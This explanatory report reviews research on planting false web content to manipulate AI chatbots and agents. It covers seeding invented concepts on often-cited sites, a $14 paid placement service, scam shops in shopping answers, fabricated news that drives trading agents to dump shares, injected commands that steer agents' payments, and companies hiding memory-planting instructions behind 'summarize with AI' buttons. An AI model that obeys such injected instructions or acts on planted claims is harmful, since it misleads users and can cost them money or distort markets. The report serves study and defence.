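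The Chinese and English platforms mostly drew on different parts of the web. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google AI and Grok, but the Chinese platforms rarely cited the big English-language sites, apart from technical ones. The most-cited sites differed even within each language, and any two platforms shared on average only about seven of their top 20. A page that misleads one platform may therefore never reach another. This limits the damage a single page can do, but it also means that a Doubao user can learn very little from a test on ChatGPT.

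Three of the Chinese services favoured their owners' sites. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share on other platforms, and Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's.

Many of the most-cited sites let strangers publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and both steps were fairly easy on 15. They describe a governance gap, in which one company decides who may post and another decides which posts to present as evidence. Where Baidu or ByteDance owns both the chatbot and the site, that company could close the gap by itself.

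In April the team posted 27 articles on nine sites that the platforms often cited. A third were about an invented concept, a third were about an invented product, and a third took one side in an existing debate about technology. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise their material in the platforms' answers. Eight of the ten platforms cited the invented concept within seven days.

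| Subject of the posts | Platforms that cited them | Answers citing them after the first citation (%) | Answers repeating their distinctive details after the first citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| One side of an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |

These percentages exclude platforms that never cited the posts and, for the other platforms, the days before they first did. Across all ten platforms and all three subjects over the full week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted post and 7.5% repeated one of its details. These overall rates are closer to what a user asking the same questions that week would have seen.

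To check that the result for the invented concept was not a fluke, the team repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and shops. It published three posts on each and asked every platform three questions a day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) repeated its details. Results varied by subject, from no platforms picking it up to eight. The overall rate was higher than the 17.5% in the first test, probably because all ten subjects were invented and none was an established debate.

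The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site that the platforms often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. Germain succeeded in a day with one article on his personal site. This may be because the site had a working journalist's name and history behind it, but the two tests also used different questions.

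On day 11 the team deleted everything. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles when the test ended four days later. A page's claims can therefore keep appearing in answers for days after the page is taken down, perhaps because a search service still uses a stored copy.

### Why an invented subject is the easiest case

Nearly all of these successes involved something that did not exist before the test. Researchers have good reasons to invent their subjects, since a phrase that appeared nowhere before must have come from the planted page if it turns up in an answer, and few people will come across a false claim about an imaginary thing. But using an invented subject also removes almost all the obstacles a false page would normally face.

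When someone invents a name and plants it on the web, a search for that name can return only the pages they wrote. A model that runs the search is almost certain to see those pages once the search service has indexed them. No other page contradicts the claim, and the model has no knowledge of its own to check it against. Asking about the invented thing also implies that it exists, as when a user asks how the Apollo-9 performs.

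Invented facts face each of these obstacles when the question is about a real subject. Suppose an earphone maker publishes three pages about a laboratory test that never took place. If a shopper asks her agent about that test by name, it may find only those three pages. If she asks for the best earphones under 100 dollars, the three pages compete with thousands of others for perhaps ten places, and any that are selected appear alongside reviews of rival brands.

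The Fudan results roughly follow this pattern, since the established debate gave the weakest signal. The invented product had no history on the web either, yet on the platforms that cited it, its details appeared in only 4.7% of answers. Questions about the product asked which one to buy, which brings in real competitors, while questions about the concept could start by asking what it was. Liu and colleagues caution that subject, competition and type of question all changed together, so they cannot say which made the difference.

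The obscurity that makes an invented subject easy to plant also limits the harm, because hardly anyone asks about something nobody has heard of. Someone planting a false claim has to spread the name first, as manipulators do when they coin a term to create a data void, or attach the claim to something people already look up. New companies fall in between because they are real and customers search for them, but little independent material about them exists.

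*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by Ahrefs, a company that sells search optimisation tools. Ahrefs made up a brand, gave it an official website with an FAQ page, and planted a fake investigation of it on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated the article's claims over the official page's, even for the founder's name. An outside investigation often does deserve more trust than a company's account of itself, and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites research in which AI search systems strongly preferred third-party pages to a brand's own. Another model in the Ahrefs test made nothing up but never used the official website, which would serve an honest new company poorly.

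### What fourteen dollars buys

Companies already sell the service that these tests imitate. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of generative engine optimization (GEO), eight in the Chinese market and five in the English one. Their advertised starting prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month, and they claimed between five and 800 clients each. Much of what they offer is ordinary marketing, such as monitoring how often chatbots mention a client. Some providers also place articles on sites that chatbots cite.

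The researchers bought the cheapest option from one vendor, for $14, to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese websites. It used accounts that had already posted for unrelated businesses, so a site that checks only for new accounts would have missed them. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details, which no platform had produced before the purchase.

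This evidence comes from one purchase, on one topic and one platform, and the topic was again an uncontested invention. It shows that the service exists and can work, but it is almost no evidence of how often clients get what they pay for. The best evidence on that point is discouraging for clients. Puerto and colleagues found that rewriting a page seldom helped, and in the Fudan test the platforms often cited the invented product without repeating the posts' claims about it, so a client who pays for citations may get nothing more.

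One seller told CCTV's undercover reporter that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into a chatbot's top three. He added that the systems changed every week, so clients had to keep paying for new articles. That may be true, but he has a financial interest in the claim. Another seller said merchants would like everyone else to stop "poisoning" the chatbots while they carry on themselves, which is almost exactly a prisoner's dilemma. Some merchants also pay to plant damaging claims about competitors. He said websites that used to earn little now publish hundreds of such articles a day, at a few dozen yuan each.

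In China, "poisoning" now refers to this whole trade, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture consensus. Its report is about investors, who could lose more money than people who buy a wristband.

### Scam shops in shopping answers

Chatbots can also send people shopping for real brands to fake shops. In November 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, from small labels to Birkenstock and Lululemon. It checked the answers for shops that impersonated a retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knock-offs. Such shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

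Podqi also found that when the chatbots showed a risky shop, they recommended it in 57% of answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of cases.

Podqi protects brands from counterfeiters, so any brand alarmed by its figures is a possible customer. It also chose the questions, and those about a brand's regional websites produced risky shops more often than others did. Small brands also fared worse than large ones. A data void would explain both patterns. If a small label has no Canadian shop, the only page that matches a question about its Canadian shop may be a fake one. The figures therefore apply to a kind of question that real customers ask, but not to shopping questions in general.

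ChatGPT's shopping results also linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, the shoemaker Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm, according to the scam-checking service Ask Silver. The copies took orders, delivered nothing and stole buyers' card details, TechSpot reports.

This evidence doesn't prove that the fraudsters were targeting chatbots. Cloned shops were deceiving people through ordinary search long before this, and may have reached the chatbots the same way. The motive matters to anyone counting cases of manipulation aimed at AI, though it makes no difference to the people who lose money.

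### How common it is

The few existing counts come from narrow sets of questions. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* tested four chatbots with questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses, or about 50. Netcraft is a security firm and, like Podqi, sells protection against what it measured. The rate it found is lower than any of Podqi's, perhaps because a large bank has a genuine, prominent login page for a chatbot to find.

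Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, used a list where a company ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. This figure counts self-promotion rather than false answers, since some of those companies may deserve first place and a chatbot can cite such a list without following it. Germain also found worse examples, including medical product reviews based on a fake study.

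The Fudan researchers planted the pages and then asked about them, so their rates do not estimate prevalence. The same limitation applies to a simulated search by the marketing firm Fractl. ConsumerAffairs reports that six of the nine models in that test recommended an invented company in at least 94% of runs, while Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out.

To measure how common manipulation is, researchers would need a random sample of the questions people ask, and would have to establish which pages behind each answer were planted. The AI companies hold those questions and do not publish them. Podqi and Netcraft, as reported, give no comparable rate for ordinary search results, so it is unclear whether a shopper is worse off with a chatbot than with a search engine. Nobody has counted the people who bought, swallowed or invested in something because of a planted page. The hardest thing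 to establish is who is behind a page. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer normally shows the address of a page it cites, but not who owns the account that posted it or whether anyone paid for the post.

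## 2025 and 2026: from misled answers to decisions at scale

Most of the evidence about what misled agents do with money comes from simulated shops and markets. One misled agent might buy a bad pair of earphones, but thousands of agents could make the same mistake at once, and in some markets that does more damage than thousands of separate mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching and negotiating far cheaper, but warn that tools that help each user can still make a market work worse. They give the example of job applications, which are now so easy to send that many firms receive several times more than in earlier years.

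### Shopping agents in mock shops

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at the page and bought one product. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly changing the listings' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure how much each change affected what the agents bought.

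All three agents favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. The researchers estimate that Claude would buy a product 4.5% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. The table shows how often an agent would buy a product after one change, if it would otherwise buy that product 10% of the time.

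| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |

The study shows biases that a manipulator could exploit, but nobody was trying to deceive the agents in this shop. The shop controls badges and positions, but a seller can buy fake reviews. If those reviews raised a product's average rating by a tenth of a star, its sales to these agents would grow by at least half.

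In another experiment, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, under instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only six of the 24 combinations of product and agent showed a significant gain, but the largest was 23.6 points. Similarly, most page edits tested in generative engine optimization had little effect. However, a seller who can test many descriptions cheaply needs to find only one that works.

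Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used manipulated content in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where agents acting for customers placed orders with agents acting for invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, made-up claims of popularity, false warnings about rivals or commands addressed to the customer's agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the most aggressive commands had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate. Commands often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and the two small models also paid it more when it falsely claimed credentials or popularity.

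The agents also made poor choices when nobody deceived them. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent's ability to look at more options than a person would is therefore not much protection in itself.

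Newer work focuses on the moment of payment. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) treats a purchase as the last of several steps, after recommending a product, shortlisting it, putting it in the cart and going to the checkout. It uses a second model to compare the shopper's stated concern with the product information. If the information does not resolve the concern, the agent must ask before buying. This could stop an agent from ordering earphones for a shopper concerned about battery life when the product information does not mention it. It is less likely to stop a purchase based on a fake laboratory test, because the second model reads the same product information as the agent.

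### Trading on false news

Unlike many retail purchases, a stock sale based on a false report cannot be undone. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. They compared the agent's decisions with and without fabricated items in its news, over roughly 10,000 decisions.

Fabricated news changed the decision 62% of the time on average, while injected instructions changed it only 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues' search agents had likewise rarely obeyed hidden commands but often accepted false evidence. The 62% counts any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not it was the change an attacker wanted. The rate for fabricated news ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the stock.

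The look of a report mattered more than its content. When Wang and Saxena removed the surface signs of credibility from a report that had always worked, it stopped working altogether, although it made the same claim. Using larger models helped only partly. GPT-4o completely resisted some kinds of manipulation but changed its decision in 93% of cases involving outright false reports, and GPT-5 did no better. When several agents debated, the overall rate of changed decisions stayed at 74%, but having them report to a central agent cut it to 9%.

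*TradeTrap* (2025) followed trading agents over a longer period. One agent overreacted to invented crises and breakthroughs, and its returns fell back toward the market benchmark's. Another agent also relied on the false stories, but its returns stayed stable because it followed a more fixed procedure that limited how it could act on them. An agent can therefore believe something false without losing much money.

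Most of these models were old by late 2026, but Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three newer ones in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They gave each model 300 shares in a company and an unsourced false report about that company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They nearly always sold all 300 shares.

They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold at least 90% of the time on a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and on a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 such decisions, and in nearly all of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

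Gemini had done much better on the original wording of the 2013 tweet, which named Barack Obama. It sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the tweet as a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently memorised this hoax from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

All these experiments put the false news directly in front of the agent, so they leave out exposure.

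### A rough count of misled decisions

The number of bad decisions depends on exposure as well as on how easily agents are misled:

misled decisions = questions × P(exposure) × P(endorsement if exposed) × P(action if endorsed)

Published figures exist for the first two probabilities, but only for narrow kinds of questions. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of chatbot answers about login pages, and Podqi found risky shops in up to 15% of one chatbot's answers about where to buy particular brands. In Bi and colleagues' test, three leading agents endorsed an invented brand in 11% to 52% of the runs in which they saw one. No comparable figure exists for how often people or agents act on such an endorsement, so the 10% in the table is an assumption.

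| Case | Exposure | Endorsement if exposed | Action if endorsed (assumed) | Misled decisions per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low published figures | 1.7% | 11% | 10% | about 190 |
| High published figures | 15% | 52% | 10% | 7,800 |
| Rare exposure (assumed) | 0.01% | 52% | 10% | about 5 |

The published figures alone produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 40. The bottom row may be more accurate for everyday questions, because Netcraft and Podqi asked about subjects that attract fraudsters. For those subjects, the exposure figures may even be too low, because both firms counted only what appeared in answers and missed any bad page that a system read but left out of its answer.

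The calculation also mixes different systems and different kinds of fakes. Podqi's chatbots recommended a risky shop in 57% of the answers that showed one, which is above the range for invented brands. The assumed 10% is the weakest number. It might be far too high for someone casually comparing earphones and far too low for an agent that installs whatever it recommends, such as the invented add-on in Chen and colleagues' software test.

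### Why it matters whether agents err together

The table gives averages, which are the same whether agents make their mistakes separately or together. The spread around the average is very different. If each of N agents has a probability p of believing a false claim, then

variance of the number misled = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of its N − 1 pairings with another agent adds r times that amount. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the number typically strays from the average.

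The table uses 1,000 agents and an error rate of 30%. Its last column shows the chance that more than half the agents are wrong. This chance depends on how the correlation arises, so the table covers a simple case in which all agents follow one shared source with probability r and otherwise judge independently.

| Correlation r | Average number misled | Standard deviation | Chance that most agents are wrong |
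|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 14 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 205 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 324 | 15% |
| 1 | 300 | 458 | 30% |

A shopper who asked all 1,000 agents and followed the majority would almost never go wrong if the agents' errors were independent. If all the agents relied on the same page, she would go wrong 30% of the time, as often as if she had asked only one. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the agents' errors more than triples the standard deviation of the number of wrong agents, because the correlation adds up across nearly half a million pairs of agents.

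Agents can share errors because they read the same sources, such as the few editable pages that kept recurring in Zhang and colleagues' searches, or because their models are alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the second cause in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between a stock's price and its true value could explain. Averaging what remained across any number of models could at most halve the variance of a single model, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.5 between models. This correlation is between trades rather than false beliefs, so the fourth row of the table is only an illustration.

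More capable models resembled one another more closely, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. Someone who checks Claude's answer against Gemini's may therefore get less of a second opinion than she expects. But the evidence is thin, because the 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared all come from the same seven models.

Similar behaviour among agents is useful when their information is good. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, prices followed true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight false comments saying that the stock's true value was well below the displayed figure. In a market with only AI agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of the random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment combined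 false evidence with something close to an instruction.

### Crashes in simulated markets

A shared mistake does extra damage in a stock market because each sale lowers the price for everyone else. Wang and Saxena used the decisions recorded from the three newer models to simulate one hour of trading in a single stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A fake headline caused a crash (a price fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run ended in a crash, whichever model the agents used.

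The speed of the sales explains much of this. When Wang and Saxena had an ordinary seller offload 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When 400 agents holding 120,000 shares between them reacted to the headline, the price fell by about 9.6%, because nearly all of them sold everything within four minutes. In the run shown in the paper, the price recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold most of their owners' shares cheaply.

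The simulation's 400 agents are few compared with the more than 150,000 agent-run accounts that the trading app Robinhood reported by September 2026. But the simulation assumes that all 400 hold the same thinly traded stock and that 14 out of 15 receive the headline. It gives no evidence that so many real agents have ever been in that position, and sales by 400 agents would hardly affect a large company's share price.

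Fairly simple measures prevented the crashes. Requiring a second source removed the headline's effect, but if the check failed for half of 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the first, 88% of runs still crashed. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall, without waiting for a model's output, reduced the average fall to 1.1%. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 headline runs because the price fell too gradually.

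Other simulations give less reason to expect crashes. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that when all the traders ran on the same frontier model, prices stayed close to what economists would expect from rational traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced assets almost exactly at their true value. The results so far depend heavily on the model, and neither finding involves planted news.

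The evidence on whether AI traders copy one another is also mixed, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). In experiments by the Federal Reserve, AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings that the researchers had shown them. Both findings can be true, and agents that ignore one another can still all follow the same false report.

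### How a claim spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also pass false claims to one another. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let six agents exchange messages, keep private notes, and search and publish on a simulated web. One agent promoted a false claim about something that did not exist, and the other five could decide for themselves whether to believe it. The researchers tested 540 such claims on ten models.

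The models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when the researchers asked about them directly. After ten rounds in the group, the share of the five agents that accepted a claim averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Even when a claim was impossible, such as a violation of physical law, 82.4% of agents running on the Qwen models accepted it.

These numbers came more from web search than from conversation between agents. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, agents that could search the web but could neither talk nor keep notes accepted the claims 85.0% of the time. The rate was 84.4% with all three abilities and 27.5% with conversation alone. In a version without interaction, acceptance was 88.1% when one of ten search results was fabricated and at least 98.0% when five or more were. So the agents mostly believed a page about a subject on which no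 other page could contradict it.

When the researchers silenced the promoter after four rounds of discussion, acceptance of its claims among agents running on two small models hardly changed over the remaining rounds. The promoter's articles were still online, and the agents still had their notes. The researchers then tried several remedies with Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Agents that still accepted the claim (%) |
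|---|---|
| None | 84.4 |
| "Official source" label on the genuine pages, from the start | 83.4 |
| Reminder to judge independently, from the start | 79.7 |
| One article refuting the claim, added later | 57.1 |
| Correction sent to every agent, later | 27.8 |

The general precautions did little, while the specific corrections worked better but required someone to know which claim was false. The false belief also affected later advice. When the researchers asked the agents to recommend three things of the same kind, they included the invented one in 13.1% to 75.8% of answers, depending on the model and on whether the agent searched again.

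### AI-written pages as sources for AI answers

Agents in this experiment published an article whenever they accepted a claim, and other agents could then find that article and treat it as evidence. This made little difference in the experiment, though people worry about the same loop on the real web, where one AI system's mistake could become another's source. When Yu and colleagues stopped the five agents from publishing, acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%, because the promoter's own articles were already convincing enough.

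The loop might matter more once the original page is gone. Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter but left its articles online, so their test cannot show whether other agents' copies would have kept the claim circulating if the originals were deleted. Extra copies might also have more effect on a subject with real competition, where Chen and colleagues found that several agreeing pages misled a search agent more often than one did.

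Some evidence comes from outside this kind of group. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which AI-written articles, added to a collection of news, changed the predictions of forecasting systems that searched it. Google's AI Overviews came close to a real loop when it cited news reports about its own glue-on-pizza mistake, but people had written those reports. Neither the experiments nor the pizza case shows what share of the pages that ordinary AI answers draw on was written by AI, and the importance of the loop depends on that share.

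### Notes that companies plant in an assistant's memory

A false claim can also persist in the notes an assistant keeps about its user. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to get themselves into these notes. In 60 days of links from email traffic, its security researchers found 50 different instructions from 31 companies for the user's assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. The companies had hidden the instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

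This begins as a prompt injection, but if it works, the result is closer to a false belief, because the assistant has no reason to suspect that anyone but the user put the note there. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its examples of serious harm, such as a company committing millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

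A short note about the user can change which sources an agent uses. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. The search results stayed the same, and only the notes changed. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

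An agent is doing its job when it follows a reader's real preference, but a user who distrusts mainstream media may not want false information. A note about such distrust raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, with large differences between models. Hagar wrote the notes as facts about the user, whereas the companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to store praise of the companies. Planted praise may have a weaker or stronger effect than Hagar's notes.

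### Harm outside the simulations

Neither these studies nor the earlier audits and live tests document large-scale harm caused by AI agents that believed planted content. The clearest harm on record is to individual shoppers whose card details cloned shops stole, but nobody knows how many of them had followed a chatbot's link.

False news has caused large losses in financial markets even without AI agents. In 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press account falsely reported explosions at the White House, and within three minutes the companies in the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in value. This makes a similar episode among AI agents plausible, and the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. But that warning is a projection, and the crashes that Wang and Saxena report happened only in a simulation.

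A smaller episode might have gone unnoticed. Economists can measure whether traders tend to trade in the same direction, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied these measures to live trading by agents, and none that recorded how agents at different firms acted in the same market. Harm to shoppers would be even harder to detect, because thousands of people each buying a poor pair of earphones would be less visible than a falling share price.

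## 2026: what companies, websites and governments have done

In 2026, search companies, publishers and regulators began to act against planted pages, although nobody has quantified the harm these pages cause. Most of the measures are meant to keep the pages away from AI systems, and few affect what a system does with a page it has read. There is little evidence so far that any of the measures work.

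### Search companies' rules against manipulation

On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search engine. The change added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, which should also make AI Overviews less likely to use them.

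Google's detailed rules ban hidden text, cloaking, paid links and pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings. They mostly concern technique rather than whether a page is true. An earphone maker might publish a single, well-written page about a laboratory test that never took place. The general ban on manipulation could apply, but Google would first have to find out that the maker had invented the test.

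Some of the rules also focus on links. Google treats it as spam to send someone a product in exchange for a write-up that links to the seller, unless the site marks the link as sponsored. But a chatbot can pick up a brand's name from a review that contains no links. Another rule forbids placing third-party content on a well-ranked site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. It exempts forums and comment sections, so it would not cover a sentence added to a busy Reddit thread. Google does not impose manual penalties under this rule on results shown in the European Economic Area.

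Podqi's later test of shopping answers can't show whether the May change helped, because it has no earlier figure for comparison and it covered Gemini, a separate product from Google Search.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to developers on 17 October and promised to filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-written text. In *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, the columnist Xunkong (2026) cautions that announcing a filter doesn't guarantee it will catch every manipulator. Xunkong also argues that DeepSeek has a good reason to try, because people who ask an AI for advice want to see fewer advertisements, and that some GEO firms will lose business as AI systems get better at checking information. That improvement may take a while, since some of the strongest models of 2026 still endorsed invented brands in at least a third of the test runs in which they saw one.

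### Ratings beside the answer, and lists of approved sources

NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its browser extension would show its reliability scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. The extension costs $4.95 a month.

The score appears after the chatbot has written its answer, so it can't prevent adoption or endorsement, only affect what the user does next. It may still be more useful than the citation alone, since only 1% of users click the links inside an AI Overview, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). But it won't help a user whose agent buys a product without showing the sources. The extension also covers about 13,000 news and information sites, which probably don't include many earphone blogs or newly cloned shops. NewsGuard offered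 no evidence in its announcement that the scores change what people believe.

There is some demand for help in judging news from chatbots. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about one in ten American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Only 24% of those who used chatbots for news found it easy to tell what was true.

NewsGuard also built a chatbot that answers only from news sources the company rates as reliable and shares revenue with their publishers. The approved list limits the chatbot's exposure to unreliable sources. Unlike a list of banned sites, it excludes unknown sites by default, so it would also keep out copied articles, such as the RT article that appeared on an Azerbaijani website.

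It also leaves out honest sites that nobody has rated. That may be acceptable for a news service, but a shopping agent would lose most of the forum threads and small review sites where people describe how a product held up after a year. Luo and Chen moved established media sites to the top of the results and found that this didn't reliably catch fake products either.

Another objection is that a few rating companies would gain a lot of power over what AI systems accept. Raters can disagree even about large outlets such as Al Jazeera, which one audit of chatbots counted as a source of state-aligned propaganda. A reader who sees a rating can ignore it, but she may never learn that a chatbot excluded a source. If several AI companies used the same list, one bad rating would cause the same mistake in all their products. Showing users the rating and letting them decide would avoid some of these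 problems, but the bad source would still appear in the answer.

AI companies can also get reliable text by paying publishers for the right to use their articles. Licensing makes an AI system more likely to read the articles but doesn't guarantee that it uses them well. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, which is a better guide to how often the chatbots misled people. Neither figure compares licensed with unlicensed sources, so it remains unclear whether licensing improves accuracy.

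### Reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often

Many publishers have instead told AI companies not to crawl their websites. They do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally obey it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites with those on 710 misinformation sites. They used the classifications of Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers and similar software.

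| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler, among sites with a robots.txt file | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuse to send pages to both of Anthropic's listed crawlers | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The first row leaves out sites without the file, which place no limits on crawlers, so it slightly understates how open both groups are. Among all working sites, about 58% of the reputable ones and 7% of the other group bar an AI crawler. The gap is fairly new, as only 23% of the reputable sites barred one in September 2023.

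Most of the misinformation sites haven't added any rules for crawlers, but they may not be trying to influence AI. Popular websites of all kinds block crawlers more often than obscure ones do. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites figures of about 25% for the top thousand websites and 10% for the top million. Whatever a site's reason for having no rules, crawlers can read it.

More than half of the reputable sites bar GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites do. Suppose that 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites write about a subject. If half of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites bar GPTBot, it can read 450 reputable sites and 95 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites then make up about 17% of the sites it can read, up from 10%. The same thing can happen when ChatGPT looks up pages to answer a question,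 because 40–50% of the reputable sites also bar ChatGPT-User, which fetches those pages.

These figures describe websites, and nobody has measured the effect on chatbots' answers. A blocked article can still reach a chatbot through a licence or a copy on another site. In NPR's test in July 2026, long after most of this blocking began, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. The imbalance probably does more harm on subjects that only two or three reliable outlets cover, because a chatbot may find none of them.

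Publishers have understandable reasons to block AI crawlers. The share of searchers who click on the top result has fallen from 27% to 11% as AI Overviews have spread, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*, and many publishers depend on those visits for advertising income. But *When Search Eats the Web* cites evidence that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI crawlers. In the paper's theoretical model, AI answers reduce the traffic that funds good writing, the best publishers withdraw first, and the quality of the remaining web falls.

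Charging AI companies for each page they fetch could give publishers a reason to stay open to them. But *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), which tested search systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and other companies, points out that a company can store one copy and use it to answer other people's questions. A publisher paid per fetch therefore can't tell how many answers used its article.

Open forums rely on moderators to deal with planted text, because blocking crawlers would still leave it there for human readers. Moderators of Reddit's supplement forums changed their rules after learning of the attack on deep-research agents, and Wikipedia's volunteers remove false text. Moderation reduces exposure but may come too late. In the Fudan tests, Doubao cited one planted post within about an hour and others days after they were deleted.

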